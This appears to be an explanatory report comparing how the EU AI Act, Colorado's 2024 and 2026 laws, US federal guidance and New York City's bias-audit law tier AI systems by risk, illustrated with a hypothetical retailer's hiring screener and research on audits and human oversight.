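A system's tier depends more on its purpose than on how advanced it is. If the vendor of the meeting summarizer added a feature that inferred employees' moods from their voices, that feature would be illegal unless it served a medical or safety purpose. The Act now bans nine practices. The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

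The retailer could not simply copy these tiers into its own policy. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it imposes few requirements on a refund agent that could lose the company a lot of money.

### Classifying the applicant screener

Suppose the retailer's screener reads job applications, scores each one out of 100 and shows recruiters the highest scores first. The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, has to decide which tier the tool belongs in before selling it. The retailer is a deployer because it uses the tool.

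The vendor would start with Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. The list covers AI intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the screener.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the tool would not count as low-risk just because a person makes every rejection. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk tier just by adding it.

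A system on the list can still be exempt under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
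- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The screener meets none of these conditions. The Commission says companies should read them narrowly, and that assigning a score or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The screener also evaluates the applications, so it does more than prepare them for a recruiter.

Even a tool that met one of the conditions would lose the exemption if it profiled people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. Predicting who will make a good cashier is profiling, though sorting people by age or height is not necessarily. The screener is therefore high-risk both because it meets none of the conditions and because it profiles people.

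The draft guidelines apply the same reasoning to other hiring tools:

| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interviews | High-risk |
| Writes a job description and decides which qualifications to require | High-risk |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter supplies | On the list, but exempt |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register | On the list, but exempt |
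| Schedules interviews | On the list, but exempt |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV, for the candidate alone | Not on the list |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not on the list |

The two job-description tools could look identical to a recruiter, but they differ in who chooses the qualifications, and that choice can determine who gets hired. This distinction is finer than those in most company policies, and it matches the likely harm quite well.

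Vendors also can't avoid the tier by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts data from CVs, another compares it with the job description and a third sorts the results, the European Commission would treat them as one system when their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

### What an exemption requires

Suppose the vendor sells a simpler version that copies information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The draft treats a tool like this as exempt, but the vendor still has to write an assessment before selling it. The assessment must describe the tool's purpose, identify the condition for exemption it meets, and explain why the tool is on the list and why it does not profile anyone. The vendor must also register the tool in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request.

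In return, neither the vendor nor the retailer has any of the Act's high-risk duties for that tool. An authority can later review the classification and order the vendor to meet all of those duties. It can also fine a vendor that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

This gives authorities the kind of record that would help the retailer's own auditor. The Commission proposed dropping registration for exempt systems in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the final text kept it.

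However, the record is incomplete because only vendors whose tools are on the list have to document and register an exemption. A vendor that decides its tool isn't on the list would do neither, so the boldest classifications leave the least evidence. For example, the vendor of an interview scheduler has to register it, while a vendor that wrongly treats a ranking tool as advice for candidates would register nothing.

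Under the draft, a general-purpose assistant is a high-risk system if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the assistant. Many vendors will presumably exclude hiring in all their materials. If the retailer then had its staff rank applicants with the assistant, it could become the provider under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's duties. A company whose rules only cover which tools are approved, and not what employees do with them, could therefore have duties it does not know about.

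### A list instead of a measurement

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but vendors do not measure either to determine a system's tier. The European Commission writes that once a system is on the list of high-risk uses, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of its risk beyond the four conditions for exemption. A tool that ranks six job applicants a year for a bakery is in the same tier as one that ranks 300,000 for a supermarket chain.

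Lawmakers or the Commission weigh risks in detail when they decide what belongs on the high-risk list, and vendors then apply that list. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider factors such as how widely companies use a type of system, whether people can reverse its effects, and how much power the user has over the people affected.

This is closer to Diver's age rule for pilots than to a medical examination. It will sometimes be too strict, as with the bakery, but it makes misclassification easier to detect, because an auditor can more easily check whether a tool ranks people than whether it ranks them fairly. Vendors classify their own products and would usually benefit from a lower tier, so giving up some accuracy for easier detection seems reasonable.

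### What varies within the high-risk tier

The high-risk tier includes software that grades students, scores borrowers, assesses asylum applications and helps control gas supplies. All of it is subject to the same articles, but some of those articles leave room for judgment:

| Duty | The same for every high-risk system | Depends on the use | Depends on company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A documented process that runs for the system's whole life | The measures chosen and the thresholds for passing tests | |
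| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A file that demonstrates compliance, which the vendor keeps for ten years | | Smaller firms can use a simplified form |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | The amount of oversight, according to risk, autonomy and context | |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written policies on 13 subjects | | How the firm implements them |
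| Logs (Article 19) | The vendor keeps those it controls for at least six months | Longer if the purpose calls for it | |

Article 9 most clearly ties controls to risk. It requires vendors to identify foreseeable risks, choose targeted measures against them, and test the system against thresholds that suit its purpose. They must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable." The screener's vendor might focus on whether the tool gives women lower scores, while the maker of a gas control system would look at what happens when a sensor fails. Both would need the same kind of process and records, but they would run very different tests.

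Some duties also apply to only part of the tier. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score individuals' credit or to price life and health insurance. The retailer would not need this assessment for hiring, but it would if it used AI to score customers' credit for a store credit card.

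The retailer would also have to monitor its screening tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, tell applicants about it and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties don't depend on whether the retailer is filling six jobs or six thousand, though monitoring six thousand hires would take more work.

The Act therefore comes close to requiring a fixed set of procedures whose contents can be adjusted. This design is sensible if the procedures take little work compared with the testing. For the bakery, where a few hours of testing might be enough, the procedures could easily take more work than the tests.

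### Proportionate to risk or to size

Much of the 2026 relief depends on company size. The Act already made allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises. The amendment extended several of those allowances to "small mid-caps," firms that have outgrown that definition but have fewer than 750 employees. Both groups can use the simplified documentation form, and the bodies that certify systems must accept it.

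There is a good argument for adjusting requirements to a firm's size, since a fixed amount of paperwork costs a small firm much more per sale. The amendment also kept the required protection in place. Article 17 lets a firm's size affect how it runs its quality system, but every firm must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed to comply.

Still, a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its AI could do. A startup with ten employees could sell a screening tool to 300 employers and rank two million job applicants a year, while a manufacturer with 20,000 employees could build one that ranks 40 applicants for its apprenticeships. The startup would get the simplified form, even though its tool affects 50,000 times as many people.

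Penalties vary with both risk and company size. Under Article 99 as adopted in 2024, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most high-risk duties. Large companies face whichever amount is higher, and small and medium-sized ones whichever is lower. A startup with €4 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €120,000 for breaching its high-risk duties, however many applicants it harmed, while a manufacturer with €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. Authorities also have to consider how serious a breach was, so they would probably fine the manufacturer far less than the maximum.

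A company that wants controls proportionate to risk should be careful about borrowing these rules. If the retailer gave its smaller stores a lighter review of the same screener, the review would be proportionate to store size rather than risk.

### How standards could make flexible duties rigid

Under the Act, vendors can look to harmonized standards to learn what thresholds are "appropriate". These are technical documents that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

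Following a standard is voluntary, but a vendor that does so is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If a standard for hiring tools specified five tests, a vendor that passed all five could easily defend its compliance. A vendor that replaced two of them with tests better suited to its product would have to show that the replacements were good enough. Article 17 also requires vendors to record how they will comply wherever they do not apply the relevant standards in full. A cautious vendor would therefore run all five tests, even if two were pointless, and might not pay for an important sixth test.

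American banks similarly turned "some fixed interval" into every year, even though their guidance offered no presumption of compliance. A standard can avoid this rigidity by requiring a vendor to set and defend its own thresholds, which would preserve most of the flexibility in Article 9.

It is too early to tell which kind Europe will get. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The European Parliament reports that the bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. It adds that the amendment cites the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

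The draft classification guidelines could become rigid in the same way. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Gowling WLG already tells most businesses that the sensible course is to use the draft as a roadmap. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, warns that a company will need a reasoned file to support any classification that contradicts it. This is probably good advice, but it leads companies to treat the guidelines' examples as rules.

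### Do unclear boundaries lead firms to round up or down?

Companies worried about classification long before the Act was final. In 2023, appliedAI, a German organization that helps businesses adopt AI, tried to classify a sample of companies' AI systems under the draft law but could not confidently classify many of them. That result is mainly of historical interest, because lawmakers later changed the text and the Commission has since provided dozens of examples.

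The Act required guidelines with these examples by 2 February 2026, but the draft didn't appear until May. Secure Privacy says the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

In theory, uncertainty could push a vendor either way. Suppose full compliance would cost €200,000 and an exemption file €10,000. If an authority rejected the exemption, the vendor would pay the €200,000 after all, plus €300,000 in fines and lost sales. If p is the chance of rejection, the expected cost of claiming the exemption is

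€10,000 + p × €500,000.

Claiming the exemption is cheaper whenever p, the chance that an authority examines the file and rejects the claim, is below 38%. Suppose a vendor thinks an authority that examined the file would have an even chance of rejecting the claim. If authorities examined every file, the exemption would cost an expected €260,000, and the vendor would treat the tool as high-risk. If they examined one file in ten, p would fall to 5% and the expected cost to €35,000, so the vendor would claim the exemption. With these numbers, how often authorities check matters more than how clear the boundary is.

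Buyers may have a different incentive. If the retailer used a dozen hiring tools from different vendors, it might apply its high-risk procedures to all of them, including the interview scheduler, to avoid checking each vendor's reasoning. This might also cost less than getting a lawyer's opinion on each tool. The retailer's controls would then be uniform even though the law sets requirements by risk.

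There is very little evidence on what firms do. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says many organizations have looked to the filter as a way out of the high-risk tier, but that it offers limited relief. This suggests that some firms want a lower classification. But the briefing gives no count, and companies that had accepted the higher tier would have less reason to ask a lawyer about the exemption. Once the rules apply, researchers could count the registered exemptions and have independent experts reclassify a sample. They would also have to find tools that vendors left off the register, which would be much harder.

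### Too heavy or too easy to escape

Businesses have mostly complained that the Act is too burdensome and unclear. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The EU later granted a 16-month delay for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems, and a 12-month delay for regulated products. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), though they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

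The missing standards are a fairly strong argument for a delay, since companies can't follow standards that haven't been written. They are a weaker argument for reducing the duties, because a vendor can test whether its screening tool gives women lower scores without waiting for a standard.

Other critics think vendors have too much freedom. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society groups urged lawmakers to remove the exemption from the draft, arguing that a company should not decide for itself whether the strict rules apply to it. The profiling exception and the public register partly address this objection, and the exemption is narrow under the draft guidelines. But a vendor still makes the first decision alone, and the register will protect applicants only if somebody checks it.

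The Act's treatment of older systems is harder to justify on grounds of risk. According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules apply to systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an old system for screening job applicants indefinitely. The vendor would also have a reason not to redesign it, even if a new design would treat applicants more fairly.

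## Have American lawmakers chosen risk tiers or fixed duties?

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Like the EU's AI Act, the law put most of its duties on high-risk systems. The state repealed it two years later, before those duties took effect. The replacement still covers only AI that influences important decisions about people, but requires much less of the companies that use it.

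### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision that significantly affected someone's access to a job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services. The retailer's applicant screener would have qualified because it ranks people for jobs, but the meeting summarizer and the refund agent would not have.

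A company using a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It also needed a risk management program that was reasonable for its size, the uses of its systems, and the amount and sensitivity of their data. The law's requirements therefore varied proportionately within the high-risk group as well as between risk groups.

The company also had fixed duties alongside these flexible ones. It had to assess each system's impact at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. It also had to check every year that the system was not discriminating. As with the American banks that validated every model annually, the interval did not depend on the risk.

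A company that complied with the list, and with any rules the attorney general added, gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Following a recognized framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted toward a separate defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations, but it did not earn the presumption by itself. Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued.

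Like Europe's harmonized standards, the presumption could have made flexible duties rigid. A company would have lost the presumption by skipping the yearly paperwork, however thoroughly it tested its screener, and would probably have kept it with complete paperwork and mediocre tests.

### What replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. The 2024 act already gave people notice, reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, so the legislature kept a revised version of those rights and removed most of the rest. For the applicant screener, the two laws compare as follows:

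| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management program | Required, and scaled to the company and its systems | None |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | None |
| Check for discrimination | Yearly, with a report to the attorney general if the company finds any | None |
| Before the decision | Notice to each applicant, with a description of the system | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
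| After a rejection | The main reasons, and how the AI contributed | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the AI's role |
| Wrong personal data | A chance to correct it | A chance to correct it |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Employers with under 50 staff | Exempt from the program, assessment and yearly check if they met certain conditions | No exemption |

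The new law has a threshold but no tiers above it. Like the EU's high-risk list, it applies regardless of how many people a tool ranks, but posting a notice costs even a small bakery very little.

Deciding which tools cross the threshold still takes judgment. The law covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. It excludes routine scheduling, customer service triage, and tools that only summarize information for a person to review. The last exclusion could leave a gap. If a résumé summarizer regularly omits applicants' best qualifications, it could change who gets hired, but the retailer could argue that it is exempt because it never scores or recommends anyone.

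The law also defines "meaningful" human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. An investigator can check the training from a certificate, but would find it much harder to show that a recruiter who upheld 98 of the software's 100 rejections was deferring to it, since those rejections may have been right.

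The attorney general may turn some of these standards into rules. Draft regulations released on August 11 include detailed tests for "materially influences" and "meaningful human review," according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. The office scheduled a hearing for October 26 and has until January 1 to adopt the rules the law requires.

Companies can still be liable for discrimination. The 2026 act confirms that people can sue under Colorado's existing laws, divides fault between the vendor and the company using the tool, and voids contracts that shift this liability from one to the other. The retailer therefore still has a reason to test its screener, but it no longer has to. A company that worries about how a jury would read bad test results might decide not to test.

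### Why Colorado changed course

When Polis signed the 2024 act, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He also objected to its "complex compliance regime," and industry pushed back extensively, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

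Supporters of the new bill presented it as a compromise. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Senate President James Coleman called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with." The same release argues that people who lose a job or a home because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected. These arguments are about burden and fairness to individuals, not about which law would prevent more discrimination.

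The compromise attracted wide support. At a Senate committee hearing on May 5, the ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition, the state hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and labor groups asked for amendments, and the summary lists nobody as opposed. It doesn't record the groups' reasons. Legislators had already postponed the stronger 2024 act, so some civil rights groups may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect over further delay.

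The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed the duty of care and the requirements for risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also points out that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue to enforce the law.

EPIC is right that notices can't do everything the missing duties would have done. Suppose the screener rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. Each woman who asks for a review might get a fair one, but she sees only her own application. Somebody has to compare results across thousands of applicants to find the pattern, and the yearly check in the 2024 act would have made that the company's job. Nobody knows whether companies would have done it well, because the act never applied to anyone.

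A lawsuit added pressure near the end. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 act. xAI argued, among other things, that the act burdened interstate commerce and that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The National Law Review notes that this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. Three days later the court paused enforcement, with the state attorney general's agreement.

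The suit did not start the repeal, though it may have sped it up. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis had released replacement language the month before the pause, and the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) credits a task force that had been working for six months.

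The pause also covers the replacement law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for that request at June 11, while LawFuel, a legal news site, tied it to the attorney general's final rules. Unless the court rules or lifts the pause first, companies could have duties in January that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

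### A high-impact tier for federal agencies

The federal government's scheme for its own AI is closer to Colorado's first law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, set it out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must follow several minimum practices:

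- It tests the system before deployment and assesses its likely impact.
- It monitors the system in use, trains the people who operate it and keeps it under human oversight.
- It gives affected people a way to appeal and takes account of feedback from users and the public.

Every high-impact use has to meet the same requirements, though the content of a test or an assessment can vary with the system. Software that helps decide who gets disability benefits would probably have to meet them all, while a tool that drafts press releases wouldn't be covered.

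The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact, though an agency's chief AI officer can decide in writing that a particular use is not. The officer can also waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

An official who signs a waiver is therefore in much the same position as the retailer's operations manager, with a public record to answer for if the system fails. Concluding that a use was never high-impact is easier, especially if the use is not on the presumed list, and it removes every minimum practice rather than only those a waiver names.

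Agencies' public inventories show that they do sort their AI uses by risk. In the 2024 inventory, under an earlier memorandum with a similar tier, they reported more than 1,700 uses and classified 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. That share could be accurate, or agencies could have avoided the label. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that most of the inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate information, but it did not check whether agencies had judged each system's risk correctly.

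### Computing power and revenue

Laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, use another kind of threshold, based on computing power and revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

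These thresholds offer certainty and are easy to apply. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts and knows its own revenue, so nobody has to predict what the model might do. Startups also avoid most of the cost. But like a rule that retires pilots at 60, the thresholds are only loosely related to the danger.

Computing power is a reasonable guide to capability among models built in similar ways, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. If a new technique halves the computing needed, another developer could build an equally dangerous model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the law. California's law partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

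Revenue has even less to do with danger. A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must report serious safety incidents but doesn't need a framework, while a company with $2 billion in revenue would need one for the same model. The EU's relief for smaller firms has the same weakness.

Above the thresholds, the laws let developers decide most of the details, including how to define levels of dangerous capability and how to respond to each. Kaplow's reasoning about rare activities supports this choice. Only a few companies train such models and the technology changes quickly, so detailed state rules would take a lot of work to write and would soon be out of date.

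The weakness is that a regulator can easily confirm that a framework exists and, with some effort, that the developer followed it, but can't easily tell whether it is good enough. A developer that promises only "appropriate testing" can easily keep that promise. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. Those audits would help most if auditors could criticize a weak framework as well as a developer's failure to follow it.

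### Do legislators prefer checkable rules too?

Legislators have some of the same reasons as companies to prefer duties that outsiders can check. Colorado's 2026 act gives the state's Department of Law $46,190 for its first budget year, on the assumption that the work will take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Someone working two days a week can check whether a company posted a notice or how soon a letter followed a rejection, but could not test many hiring models for bias. Vague duties also invite lawsuits like the one xAI filed.

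Cost to business seems to best explain why Colorado's legislature dropped both the duty of care and the yearly impact assessment, since cost was the main complaint about the 2024 act. Ease of checking alone doesn't explain it, because a regulator could easily ask to see a yearly assessment. Unlike a manager who orders a needless review, legislators hear from the companies that would have to pay.

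Under these pressures, companies tend to give low-risk uses too much scrutiny, while a legislature that wants duties to be cheap and easy to check may ask too little of high-risk ones. The Colorado law could also encourage uniformity inside companies. The retailer, for example, might post the same AI notice for every tool rather than pay a lawyer to decide which tools materially influence a decision.

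OMB may have been able to ask for more because it was writing rules for the government's own staff, and Diver thought such rules could be more complicated than rules for the public. It also didn't have to persuade private companies to pay for the tests.

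## When does a uniform control only look rigorous?

A regulator can easily check that a company posted a notice or filed a yearly report, but neither necessarily protects anyone. A control is compliance theater if people perform it and somebody records this as evidence of compliance, but the harm the rule targets does not fall.

The hypothetical retailer's 30-question form is theater if staff complete and file every copy but applicants fare no better than they would have without it, even if nobody intended that result. If staff never fill in the form, the company is breaking its own rule, which is a different problem. If the form catches one biased hiring tool a year, it does some good, though perhaps not enough to justify the work it takes.

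It is hardest to establish whether a control reduced harm, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Much of the research on AI controls measures only what people did. A control that nobody has tested with such a comparison is unproven, though it may still be useful.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Each year, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. These duties are the same for every covered tool, so the law is a uniform control within its scope.

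For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and spent up to half an hour per employer looking for audits and notices. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much their recruiters rely on the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied,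 and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The study calls this situation "null compliance," because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is hiding an audit or never owed one. The sample was also unusual, consisting mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates for professional jobs.

The city did little to find out more. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department found one problem in the 32 posted bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.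 City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

In testimony on another bill, the department, known as DCWP, said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. That is little reassurance, because applicants may not know when a covered tool has scored them, and their calls may not get through. The trained students often failed to find the documents after clicking through more than 15 pages of an employer's website, and ordinary applicants would presumably do worse.

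### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The main figure in each is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 satisfies this law by posting the number, although other discrimination laws still apply.

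Some of the audits could hardly have detected bias. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor gave made-up applicants random scores. Random scores average about the same for every group, whatever the real tool does, so a badly biased tool would have received much the same report as a fair one.

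Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to the retailer, and its screener passes 200 of the men and 180 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the screener rejected them, the women's pass rate would be 180 / 500 = 36% and the ratio would be 0.72. If it passed them, the ratio would be 1.12. The published 0.90 could therefore hide a problem or understate how well women did.

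Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably did not all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Employers may also have withheld bad results. In the first 13 distinct reports, *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well recommend this, because a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

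But employers did disclose some unfavorable results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure conflicts less with the earlier one than it appears to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios. Employers take a legal risk by posting such results, and the results give applicants and regulators something to follow up.

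### Was the uniform audit at fault?

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't find out from the public record because they don't know which employers use covered tools. The audit based on random scores is theater, and most of the other audits are unproven. A missing audit doesn't count as theater because it gives no appearance of rigor.

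Much of the failure probably came from letting employers decide whether the law covers them. This is a classification problem, and a tiered system has more boundaries to argue about than a law with a single threshold. If New York had required an audit of every tool that scores or ranks applicants, the control would have been more uniform and harder to escape. A register of exempt tools like the EU's would also have helped. The city's experience is therefore a warning about unchecked self-classification at least as much as about uniform audits.

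Discretion does not explain the weak audits, though. Even if all 391 employers had posted a report, some would still have used random scores, pooled data or incomplete records. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard format, and tests for more kinds of bias. The first two are also uniform requirements, and they would make the law much easier to study.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, though the study may reveal little about applicants who were not hired.

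### A person who checks every output

The retailer's uniform policy also requires a person to check everything its AI produces. Governments have adopted similar rules for some of their own decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared them with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people usually can't perform the oversight these policies assign them.

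One reason is automation bias, the tendency to look less closely once a machine has given an answer. People miss problems the system didn't flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.

An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, which makes it hard for the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes when asked to. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its answer don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

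Reviewers who disagree with the software can make things worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score. Yet some regulators treat frequent disagreement as a sign that oversight is real.

A made-up example shows why that sign is unreliable. Suppose the retailer's screener makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A recruiter overrides 60 decisions, of which 20 were wrong and 40 were right. This recruiter looks active and independent in the log, but errors have risen from 100 to 120. A second recruiter who overrides only 15 decisions, all of them wrong, looks more like a rubber stamp but cuts errors to 85.

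Some evidence is more favorable to human review. Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Also, most of the research Green reviews concerns software that predicts something uncertain, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a reviewer can't look up the right answer. With the retailer's cleaning assistant, anyone who knows that bleach and ammonia produce a poisonous gas can spot the dangerous answer if they read it. Human review probably works better when the reviewer knows the subject independently and has time to think.

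Newer research on AI that writes text also suggests that oversight takes careful design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that is usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving these people meaningful help is far from simple. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing scientific literature that requires researchers to approve each stage. It notes that studies of such systems rarely examine whether users trust output they haven't checked, and it asks the tool's users about this.

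The same paper cites an earlier experiment with interfaces that force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. People relied on the AI less when using these interfaces, but they also liked them less. A company that chooses its review software by asking staff which version they prefer could therefore end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

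Even an ineffective reviewer can be useful to managers, because the reviewer can take the blame. Green describes a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. But the chief had also said the system was wrong about 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

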